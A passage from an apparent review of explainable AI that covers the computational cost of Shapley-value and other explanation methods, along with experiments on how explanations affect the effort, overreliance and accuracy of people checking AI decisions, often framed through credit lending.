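Evaluations commonly report explanation time as a ratio to prediction time. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) shows that this ratio can be badly misleading. Tolay trained three tree-based models to detect attacks on internet-connected devices and timed TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, on a laptop-class processor.

| | Single decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
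|---|---|---|---|
| Predict one record | 0.05 ms | 14.1 ms | 0.27 ms |
| Explain one record | 1.3 ms | 125.6 ms | 3.3 ms |
| Ratio for one record | 25 | 9 | 12 |
| Explain one record in a batch of 5,000 | 1.1 ms | 140.2 ms | 0.29 ms |
| Ratio for the batch | 13,026 | 28,217 | 358 |

For one record, the random forest has the lowest ratio of explanation time to prediction time, but by far the longest wait. Its ratio rises from 9 for one record to 28,217 for 5,000, although the time per explanation hardly changes. The forest can predict 5,000 records in 25 ms, less than twice its time for one, whereas TreeSHAP is no faster per record in a batch. The ratio therefore reflects how well the model predicts in bulk more than how quickly it can be explained.

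Batch figures can also make a single explanation look faster than it is. XGBoost takes 0.29 ms per explanation in a batch of 5,000, but 3.3 ms, eleven times as long, to produce just one. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) presents a model that outputs Shapley values along with its prediction. The model explained 1,000 records of census data in 0.0026 seconds, compared with 57 seconds for Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose SHAP tool. That averages 2.6 microseconds per explanation, but only for a user explaining 1,000 records at once.

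In *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for clinical AI before deployment, a model passes the latency test if its mean time to process a whole batch of patients is 500 ms or less. A model that usually took 100 ms per batch but needed three seconds for one batch in ten would pass.

In other systems, the explanation adds little to the total delay because the steps around the model take much longer. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) presents a cloud security pipeline that looks for stolen credentials. The model takes 180 ms and SHAP takes 220 ms, so the explanation more than doubles the computing time. But the cloud provider's log takes about 8 seconds to arrive, and the other steps take another 2 seconds, so SHAP accounts for only 2% of the 10.4-second total. Removing it would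 not noticeably shorten the wait, and an end-to-end test might not reveal that it had become twice as slow. The evaluator therefore needs to time the explanation stage separately as well as the whole pipeline.

The 220 ms is also the time taken to explain the wrong model. Pandey and colleagues ran SHAP on an XGBoost model, but the risk score that restricts a session is a weighted sum of eight features plus a small term from a different model, an Isolation Forest. The weighted sum doesn't need SHAP, because multiplying each of the eight weights by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value gives that part's exact Shapley values.

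### What each method has to compute

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features. A credit model with 30 features, for example, has 2³⁰ subsets, or about 1.07 billion. With a reference group of 100 past applicants, the software would run the model 100 times for each subset, filling in the absent features from a different applicant each time, and average the outputs. One explanation would therefore need 107 billion model runs, which would take about 30 hours at a million runs a second.

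**Sampling methods** use a small share of the subsets. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) explains that Kernel SHAP gives most weight to very small and very large subsets. With 2,000 subsets and the same 100 reference rows, it needs 200,000 model runs, which take 0.2 seconds.

Sampling subsets introduces error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of subsets. Halving the error takes four times as many subsets, so going from 2,000 to 8,000 requires 800,000 runs and increases the time from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Suppose 2,000 subsets leave each attribution with a standard error of 1 point, and the true values of the fourth and fifth most important features are 6 and 5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the software will put these two features in the wrong order about 24% of the time with 2,000 subsets and about 8%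 with 8,000. In a refusal letter with room for four reasons, that mistake would replace the fourth most important reason with the fifth.

Cutting the reference rows from 100 to 10 would also make the explanation ten times faster. But it would compare the applicant with ten people instead of 100, and choosing a different ten could change the reasons. The computation can also run out of memory before it reaches the time limit. *ShaTS* (2025) varied the number of subsets and reference rows for an industrial system that takes a new reading every second. Kernel SHAP often missed the one-second limit, and larger settings often exceeded the graphics card's 16 GB of memory.

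**Tree methods** avoid sampling by working through the branches of each tree. TreeSHAP's running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. This helps to explain the gap in Tolay's results, where 5,000 explanations took 701 seconds for the random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost. The forest had 150 trees and XGBoost had 300, but the forest's trees could be 20 levels deep, compared with 8 for XGBoost. XGBoost's own fast code for computing SHAP values may also account for part of the gap. The two models were almost equally accurate, but at the measured rates a million explanations would take 39 hours for the forest and five minutes for XGBoost. A lender that expects to explain every decision should therefore time the explanations before it chooses the model.

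A faster explanation method may define an absent feature differently. TreeSHAP can fill in absent features from the training records that reached each branch, instead of from a chosen reference group. When it does, its values may differ from Kernel SHAP's even if both calculations are exact.

Other models have structure that an explainer can exploit. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) computed exact Shapley values for product-kernel models with 50 features in just over two seconds. Approximating them by sampling only 500 subsets took about 30 seconds and was less accurate.

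**Gradient methods** need repeated passes through a neural network. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradient method to explain why a warning score for data-centre equipment has changed since the last reading. Each explanation takes 260 gradient calculations, 65 on each of four paths between inputs. Running them in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation. Tree-based credit models have no useful gradients, so most lenders cannot use these methods.

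**Language models** take time and money for every token they read or write. Writing a rationale adds about 590 ms to Protect's median text response. Computing SHAP values for a language model takes far longer. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 calls for one explanation. If each call took as long as one of Protect's labels, and the calls ran one after another, that explanation would take 29 seconds, roughly 50 times as long as writing a rationale. Developers therefore have a strong reason, unrelated to fidelity, to prefer written rationales.

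### Ways to cut the delay

A product that needs fast explanations can train an amortised explainer, a second model that outputs the attributions in one pass. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, describe how the best-known example, FastSHAP, learns. Training repeatedly picks an input x and a random subset S of its features, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

E[ ( v(S) − Σ φ̂ᵢ(x) over i in S )² ],

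where φ̂ᵢ(x) is the explainer's attribution to feature i, and v(S) is now the change from the reference output. The attributions for each subset should add up to the effect of that subset. With the right weights on the subsets, the best possible explainer outputs the Shapley values. It never sees a correct Shapley value during training, so nobody has to compute a large set of them first.

Because production risk systems often have only milliseconds, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, trained amortised explainers for eight definitions of the Shapley value. For the two best definitions, the explainer found the same top feature as a long Kernel SHAP run 90% of the time. For the worst, which used counterfactuals as reference inputs, the figure was 53%.

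They describe the match as generally high, and for many purposes it is. A lender should be less comfortable with a 10% mismatch, because it could mean that one letter in ten gives the wrong main reason. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since the long Kernel SHAP runs are also estimates and two features with nearly equal attributions can easily swap places. To test this, a lender could check whether the mismatches disappear when it ignores near-ties.

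An amortised explainer also goes out of date. If it receives only the application, it will give the same explanation even after the credit model changes. A lender that updates the credit model on Monday and the explainer on Friday will send out reasons based on the old model in between. For the same reason, such an explainer would fail the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, since scrambling the credit model's weights would not change the explainer's output until someone retrained it. The lender therefore has to retrain the explainer for every new version of the credit model.

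A system can also compute explanations in advance and reuse them. Rajkumar and colleagues' system keeps showing the last explanation until the score moves unexpectedly, the inputs drift or the explanation gets too old. In a simulated data centre, it computed a fresh explanation for only 8% of temperature readings and 5% of power readings. The average time per reading fell from 63 to 10 ms, but a reading that triggers a fresh explanation still waits for the full calculation.

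A reused explanation is also out of date, since it describes an earlier change in the score. Rajkumar and colleagues handle this well by labelling reused explanations as cached context and claiming accuracy only for fresh ones. In one of their two public datasets, however, a quarter of the fault events triggered no fresh explanation. A lender that generated explanations of its existing customers' credit limits overnight would likewise risk giving an outdated explanation whenever a customer's file changed in the morning.

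Explaining only some decisions saves work without making any single explanation worse. Tolay tested this on a set of records that was half attacks and half harmless traffic. Explaining only the records that the model flagged as attacks cut the work by about 51%, but it left every missed attack unexplained, because the model had classified those as harmless. Extending the explanations to cover about 95% of the missed attacks reduced the saving to between 15% and 23%. Similarly, a lender that explains only its refusals can write its refusal letters, but it will have no explanations on file for an auditor who wants to know why the model approved loans that later went bad.

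The lender can also generate the explanation later, with no loss of fidelity if it keeps the application, the exact version of the model and the reference data. A US lender has 30 days to send an adverse action notice, so it has no reason to use a rough estimate for the letter when a longer run would take seconds or even hours. It could show a loan officer a quick estimate while the applicant is on the telephone and put the slower result in the letter, provided it checks how often the reasons differ, since an applicant who is given two different reasons has grounds to doubt both.

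### Rationales written after the label

Protect makes fast decisions by writing the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the label. The explanation could still describe the cause correctly, because Protect can use the message and its own earlier processing of it when writing the explanation, but nothing in the training ensures this. Protect learned from explanations that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, wrote for its own labels. Protect's explanations resemble those and can be plausible without describing how Protect chose its label.

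The label and the explanation may share some of their processing. For sexism in text, training with explanations raised the F1 score for violations, which balances missed violations against false alarms, from 92.7 to 95.0. When the product is running, the explanation comes too late to affect the label, so learning to explain must have changed how the model classifies. The evidence is weak, though, because the same training lowered the score for toxicity in text from 82.7 to 79.6.

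Avinash and colleagues also trained versions that write out their reasoning before the label. An evaluator can test that reasoning by editing it, but the product has to wait for it before acting. The version that only reasoned beforehand was slightly worse at finding violations in all four categories than the version that explained itself afterwards. For privacy, its F1 score was 60.5, compared with 65.1 for the other version. A developer considering only speed and accuracy would therefore choose the later explanation, even though it cannot affect the label.

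The fast label makes the explanation quick to check. If Protect's explanation cites a phrase, the software can delete the phrase and run the message again, which takes about 65 ms. If the label changes to "Passed", the phrase was necessary for the original verdict. If it stays at "Failed", the phrase may still have contributed, but the explanation left out something that was enough on its own to fail the message. This check can run after the product has acted, so the user doesn't have to wait for it.

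### Explainers trained on fidelity scores

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained an amortised explainer to score well on fidelity. They ran up to 14 existing explanation methods on each training example, dropped near-duplicates, and discarded any explanation that did poorly on any of ten fidelity scores. The explainer, a neural network, learned to imitate the remaining explanations. Training then shifted towards increasing the correlation between its attributions and the changes in the model's output when features are removed.

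The finished explainer is fast. These are the average times per explanation in milliseconds:

| Method | Photographs | News articles | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Single gradient | 11.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 95.1 | 58.5 | 2.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 68.9 | 107.0 | 37.6 |
| LIME | 121.1 | 112.4 | 16.1 |

DeepFaith was 31 times as fast as Integrated Gradients on photographs, 135 times as fast on news articles and 24 times as fast on the health survey. The table doesn't include medians or tail latencies. It also leaves out training time, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge but do not measure.

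The paper's figures give a minimum for that computing time. The photograph experiments ran 14 methods on 20,000 images. The runtime table covers nine of them, which would take about 3.2 hours in total at the listed speeds. DeepFaith saves 92 ms each time it replaces Integrated Gradients, so it would have to produce about 124,000 explanations to save that much time. The actual break-even point is higher, because the 3.2 hours exclude the other five methods, the ten fidelity scores for each explanation, and the training of the network itself. A large online service would reach that point quickly, but a lender with a few thousand applications a year never would.

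Kernel SHAP and LIME ran with only ten samples each. A realistic number would have made them slower and more accurate, so the comparison understates DeepFaith's speed advantage and probably overstates its fidelity advantage. The health data had only eight features, so evaluating all 256 subsets would have given exact Shapley values.

DeepFaith had the best average rank on the ten fidelity scores in all 12 of the paper's tasks, though it tied for first place in two. This is less impressive because the same ten scores were used to choose the explanations that DeepFaith learned to imitate, and four of them closely resemble its second training goal. Each score is computed by removing features in a particular way, for example by setting them to zero. An explainer can learn how the model responds to that kind of removal and still be wrong about how it responds to another. Picard and colleagues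 found unstable rankings, which makes this a real danger. The appendix also prints identical results for two different image tasks, so at least one set must be a mistake.

Guo and colleagues offer a proof that one explanation can be the best on all ten scores at once, which would make the scores a safer target. However, the proof assumes an attribution whose sums put every pair of feature sets in the right order, and many models have no such attribution. In the four-factor credit model used earlier, removing short history lowers the log-odds by 4 and removing the delinquency lowers them by 3, so history needs the larger attribution. Removing high utilisation lowers them by 4 and removing the inquiries by 2.5, so utilisation needs a larger attribution than inquiries. History and utilisation together must then have a larger sum than delinquency and inquiries together. But removing history and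 utilisation lowers the log-odds by only 4, and removing the other two lowers them by 5.5, so no four attributions can satisfy all three comparisons.

A high score is better evidence when the test played no part in the training. A lender could compare the explainer with long Kernel SHAP runs on new applicants, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did, or change the reference group. It could also build a known rule into a copy of the credit model, train an explainer on that copy without using the rule to select or tune the explainer, and check whether the explanations reflect the rule.

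## Experiments on the effort explanations demand

The verification cost is the time and mental effort a loan officer needs to check a refusal using its explanation. An officer who skips the check may accept a wrong refusal (overreliance), and one who distrusts the system may overrule a correct refusal (underreliance).

### Instruments for measuring effort

Response time is the easiest measure to collect, because software can log it without disturbing anyone. But the result depends on when the clock starts. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, displayed explanations word by word to encourage people to read them, and started the clock only when the last word had appeared. At the average display speed, this left out about six seconds of possible reading time for a 100-word explanation. For participants who saw only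 a prediction, the clock ran from the start. Response time also doesn't show whether an officer is checking the file or answering an email.

The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire from 1988, measures how much effort people say a task took. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, used a five-question version covering how mentally demanding the task was, how rushed people felt, how successful they felt, how hard they had to work, and how insecure, discouraged or stressed they were. The question about success is a problem when testing explanations, because an officer who confidently accepts a wrong refusal will feel successful, which lowers the reported workload.

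A task can also feel easier without taking less time. Yu and colleagues had 836 people do short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article, either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The chatbot lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale but saved no time overall. Time and reported effort had a correlation of only 0.26, so either one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. A separate sample of 401 people expected the chatbot to save more than a minute per task. A lender that asks its officers whether explanations save time may therefore learn only whether the work feels easier. The study tested AI help in general, not explanations. It also dropped wrong answers before comparing times, so it cannot show whether the easier work was also worse.

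A secondary task measures spare attention. For example, a loan officer might review applications while pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, and slow or missed presses would suggest that the explanation takes more attention. This method does not rely on self-reports, but it interferes with the work, so it suits a laboratory better than a live lending desk. It also cannot show whether the attention went into checking the refusal or deciphering a chart.

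If the product keeps explanations behind a button, the lender can count how often officers open them. These counts come from real work, but an officer may open an explanation without reading it, or leave it closed because the case is obvious.

Finally, an experimenter can put a price on effort by offering people a choice between a harder task for full pay and an easier one for less, then adjusting the lower pay until they have no preference. The difference in pay is what the saved effort is worth to them, including any boredom or annoyance they avoid. However, people may accept lower pay for a convenient screen even if it does not improve their decisions.

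### Low effort can mean clarity or inattention

Suppose a lender tests four explanation designs against a screen with no explanation. Officers review 100 recommendations per design, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The lender has to plant the wrong ones, because it cannot check real refusals against repayment. These are invented results:

| Explanation | Time per case | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
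|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| Clear | 30 s | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 88 |
| Reassuring | 30 s | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 82 |
| Thorough | 90 s | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 88 |
| Confusing | 90 s | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |

The clear and reassuring designs both halve officers' response time. Officers catch 16 of the 20 errors with the clear design but only four with the reassuring one, fewer than with no explanation. The reassuring design still produces higher overall accuracy than no explanation, because officers accept nearly every recommendation and most are right. A long response time is also ambiguous, since it can come from useful checking or from confusion.

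Overall accuracy becomes more misleading as the model improves. If 95% of recommendations were right and officers accepted the same shares of right and wrong ones, about 94% of decisions would be correct with the reassuring design and about 90% with the clear one. A lender comparing overall accuracy would pick the reassuring design, even though officers using it miss 80% of the errors. The lender therefore has to report acceptance of right and wrong recommendations separately. Reporting only overreliance is not enough, because an officer who rejects every recommendation would show no overreliance while also rejecting all the right ones.

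*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. In 20 of the 22, at least some participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. This lets researchers distinguish people whom the AI misled from those who would have made the same mistake alone. The distinction is important in yes-or-no decisions because someone tossing a coin would agree with half of the wrong recommendations. But deciding first also takes effort, so the measured workload may differ from that of a product that shows its recommendation immediately.

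In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to judge eight loan requests each. When the AI displayed high confidence, people followed it more often and reported a lower mental load. They may have used the confidence figure sensibly or simply checked less, and the load score can't distinguish between the two. Counterfactual explanations improved overall accuracy even though people found them less understandable. They also reduced mental load and increased reliance when the AI was right. A lender who chose a design by its understandability ratings would therefore have passed over the one that worked best.

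### Five experiments with mazes

Many experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking those explanations took about as much work as doing the task unaided. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit and check only when the effort is low enough.

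For example, suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and a loan officer thinks catching an error is worth 20 minutes of work. A check is then worth 4 minutes of work on average. If a check takes 10 minutes without an explanation and 2 minutes with one, the officer will check only when there is an explanation. If the case is so simple that a check takes 1 minute without an explanation, the officer will check whether or not there is one. If the explanation is so dense that using it takes 9 minutes, the officer will not check.

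Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this argument with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

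The first four studies measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The estimates below are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first.

| Study | New participants | Comparison | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Medium maze against easy, no explanation | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
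| 1 | | No explanation against highlighted path, easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | | No explanation against highlighted path, medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1 | | No explanation against highlighted path, hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | 170 | Written directions against highlighted path, medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2 | | Written directions against highlighted path, hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
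| 3 | 31 | No explanation against path that stops at the wall, hard | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| 3 | | No explanation against path that turns blue after the wall, hard | 41.70 (5.06 to 153.76) |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents, hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 4 | | No explanation against highlighted path, hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, and the fourth study replicated this result with new participants. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") contained the same information as the path but were tedious to follow, and people who received them overrelied about as much as people with no explanation. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance, as the argument predicts, because it made catching an error worth more.

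The evidence that explanations help more in harder tasks is weaker than it looks. Vasconcelos and colleagues take their result for easy mazes as confirming that the highlighted path made no difference there, but the interval for that result includes the effect they found in hard mazes. The two effects differ by about 1.6, and a rough calculation from the printed intervals puts the difference between −0.6 and 3.7, so it could be due to chance. The comparison between written directions and highlighted paths is stronger evidence because it directly tests the effort an explanation demands.

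In the third study, nobody who saw the path turn blue accepted a wrong suggestion. This probably explains the enormous estimate, since many statistical models cannot produce a sensible comparison when one group made no errors. The group had only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the true error rate could easily be a few percent.

The fifth study measured what explanations were worth to 76 people. They chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and also getting an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 and was supposed to fall each time someone chose the explanation and rise each time they declined it. The study valued the explanation at 100 minus the offer reached after five choices. Highlighted paths were worth 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5 to 29), and 19 credits more than written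 directions (10 to 28). The stakes were tiny, as 100 credits were worth 10 cents in medium mazes and 5 cents in easy ones.

The printed formula for the offers does not work as described, because it averages the last two offers whenever someone chooses the explanation. A person who chooses the explanation at an offer of 50 credits is next offered 25, but choosing it again raises the offer to 37.5. Someone who chose the explanation every time would finish at about 33, so the measured value of an explanation could never exceed 67 credits. If the experiment's software used this formula, the results understated how much explanations were worth to the people who liked them most.

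Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking, for instance by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people also accepted fewer correct recommendations. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a lender that chose its screens by satisfaction survey would probably reject the most effective ones.

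### What a reader can verify

The highlighted path is an unusually good explanation because it proves whether the suggested route works. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. It compares the maze to a class of computing problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match can take an exhaustive search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

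Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In three others, people and AI together also did better, but this happened even when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, without an explanation. The pattern fits their argument well, though they classified the explanations after the results were known.

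Most explanations in lending do not allow this kind of check. An officer can verify that debt payments are 40% of income, but not that the applicant would default. Fok and Weld conclude that fidelity is largely irrelevant to decisions about single cases, because an accurate explanation of a bad refusal may look much like an accurate explanation of a good one. A lender could therefore improve the fidelity of its explanations without reducing overreliance. Higher fidelity would still help an auditor who wants to know how the model works, but Fok and Weld exclude such uses from their argument.

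### Explaining credit decisions to consumers

An experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) included errors that people could check and errors that they could not. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine that they had applied for credit and to accept or challenge five decisions, with a payment for each right answer. Two decisions were correct. The other three were wrong refusals:

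- The lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant's profile did not.
- The algorithm relied entirely on debt collection accounts and ignored favourable facts such as an income of £180,000.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant features, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant received one of four explanations. The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants, but did not show which items the algorithm had used. The second listed only the features used, with their importance and the direction of their effect. The third added averages and data sources to that list, and the fourth also gave the exact decision rule. The table shows how many people rightly challenged each refusal.

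| Explanation | Wrong data | Reliance on one feature | Relevant features ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available data (baseline) | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Features used | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| Features used, averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The same, with the decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were slightly better at spotting wrong data but much worse at spotting bad logic. They did not notice the difference, and were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely than the baseline group to feel confident about challenging a wrong decision and 12 to 16 points more likely to call the information sufficient. On the two correct decisions, all four groups scored about the same, at over 90%.

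Belton and colleagues suggest that explaining the algorithm's logic encourages people to check whether the lender followed it rather than whether it makes sense. The best evidence is that adding the decision rule to an otherwise identical explanation lowered detection of the one-feature error from 71% to 59%. The drop from the baseline has another possible cause. The baseline message put the applicant's large income next to the average of £43,166, while a list of the features used left that income out, so people had to notice it in the applicant's profile.

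In the mock messages reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the lender reconsiders a refusal only if the applicant gives a valid reason. The annex reports how many of the people who challenged each refusal picked the right type of error from a list. Multiplying that share by the share who challenged the refusal gives the proportion of all participants who both challenged it and identified the right type of error. With the list of features used, this proportion was 75% for wrong data, up from 63% with the baseline, and 16% for ignored features, down from 31%. Information about the model therefore helped people considerably with the error they could check against the profile, but hindered them with the one that required their own judgement.

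Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any explanation is better than none. Three of the five decisions were wrong refusals, a far higher error rate than most applicants would expect from a lender, and Belton and colleagues had warned participants that the algorithm could make errors, so real applicants may challenge decisions much less. They also did not report reading time or workload, so it is unclear whether the explanations that hid bad logic were also the easiest to read.

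### Explanations that persuade

Language models can make an explanation more convincing without making the answer easier to check. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, about either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

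People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was borderline significant, and extremely persuasive explanations had no clear effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so following it more often should have raised people's accuracy if their acceptance of right and wrong predictions had risen by the same amount. For accuracy to stay level, acceptance of wrong predictions has to rise by 7 percentage points for every 3-point rise in acceptance of right ones. An exploratory analysis found a pattern of this kind, in which much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from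 wrong ones, much as the reassuring design did in the invented example.

Extreme persuasion also slowed people down, even though the timing excluded the period when the text was appearing. They may have been arguing with the text or trying to work out what it meant, but the extra time didn't make them more accurate. Of the 80 people in each group, 24 with the prediction alone and 25 with neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 18 and 19 in the two persuasive groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

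Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with some newer models, which write better, but did not expect substantially different results. The experiment did not test whether the explanations accurately described the model they explained.

### How people read attributions

Effort measures show how long people spend on an explanation but not what they do with it. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while using explanations to guess an AI's output, such as whether it had labelled a wine high or low quality. They then turned the strategies they heard into computer models and fitted these to the answers of 335 online participants.

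When people saw attributions with a direction, drawn as bars pointing towards one label or the other, they added up the bars. When the bars showed only how important each feature was, their strategies varied. Between 37% and 39% of sessions fitted a strategy of guessing the missing directions from earlier examples and then adding up the bars. Another 22% to 35% fitted a strategy of ignoring the explanation and looking only at a few feature values. One student gave up on the importance scores because predictions based on them were "sometimes" wrong.

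Adding up the bars takes little effort and works well for this task, because Shapley values sum to the whole gap they explain. A loan officer could use the same method to work out that the model refused an applicant, but could do so without thinking about the applicant and would learn nothing about whether the refusal was right. Some participants did learn more than how to add up the bars. People who had trained with either kind of explanation predicted the AI's output better than people who had never seen one, even after the explanation was removed.

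Random guessing fitted the answers of 14.2% of participants better than any strategy did. Some of these people could look like efficient readers in a response-time log. Rawshan and colleagues had also excluded 165 people, a third of those tested, who failed questions about how to read the screen. Lenders also send refusal letters to people who would fail such questions, so the results probably overstate how well applicants would read an attribution.

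## Pooled studies and trials with working professionals

Most participants in the laboratory experiments on effort and overreliance were online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. A loan officer, by contrast, knows the job, handles many files a month and is accountable for the results. To find out whether explanations help in real work, researchers have pooled many small experiments and run a few trials with professionals doing their usual tasks.

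### The average effect of an explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. All measured how often people chose correctly in a classification task, such as predicting whether a borrower would repay. The first comparison, with 4,589 participants, tested AI advice with explanations against no help. The second, with 7,706 participants, tested AI advice with explanations against AI advice without them, so only the second isolates what the explanations add.

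Haag reports standardised differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would mean five more correct decisions in every 100.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
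| Explained AI against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Same, leaving out the high-risk studies | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Same, examples of similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
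| Same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

For those loan officers, the explanations would add about one correct decision in 100. A vendor who quoted 0.52 would be crediting the explanations with an improvement that came mostly from the AI's predictions. A trial would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, which helps explain why single experiments disagree. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) could pool only nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and found no effect of explanations beyond that of the predictions.

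Even the small gain is doubtful. Haag graded each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers, for example, whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they excluded anyone afterwards. Weaker studies tended to report larger benefits, and without the four high-risk studies the interval includes zero. However, four studies are few, and they may differ from the others in ways unrelated to their quality. In the comparison with no help, the effect was instead larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

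Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation (p = 0.49), but that doesn't show that they work equally well. The interval for counterfactuals is wide enough to include a modest gain, like the one Cau and Spano saw with loan requests, or an equally modest loss.

### What pooling can hide

An average can combine helpful explanations with harmful ones. In one pooled experiment, by Bauer and colleagues, people predicted whether borrowers would repay. Attributions sometimes led them to rely on the model's wrong predictions, and they did worse than people who saw only the model's predictions. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged the fat content of meals and did better when they saw similar examples. A rough calculation from Haag's figures suggests the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.5. Most of this spread comes from five of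 the 68 comparisons, so the effect in a typical setting is probably less extreme.

Part of the variation may come from how well people do without an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot deceptive text. Without explanations, they did little better than guessing, and all three kinds of explanation helped. Explanations may help experienced loan officers less.

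Haag pooled only accuracy, so an explanation that doubled the time per case would look no worse than one that saved time. An explanation that merely reassures people can also look good when only overall accuracy is measured. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one condition can affect the next. This exclusion is statistically sound, but it rules out the usual design for trials with scarce professionals, including the two trials that follow.

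### Two trials with the same fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with three professional fraud analysts who review card payments for an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk orders and declines high-risk ones, and the analysts decide the uncertain cases. The trial used 1,300 of these cases. Analysts saw 200 with the order details alone, 200 with the model's risk score added, and 300 with explanations from each of three attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (which is for tree-based models). Each explanation showed six features, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

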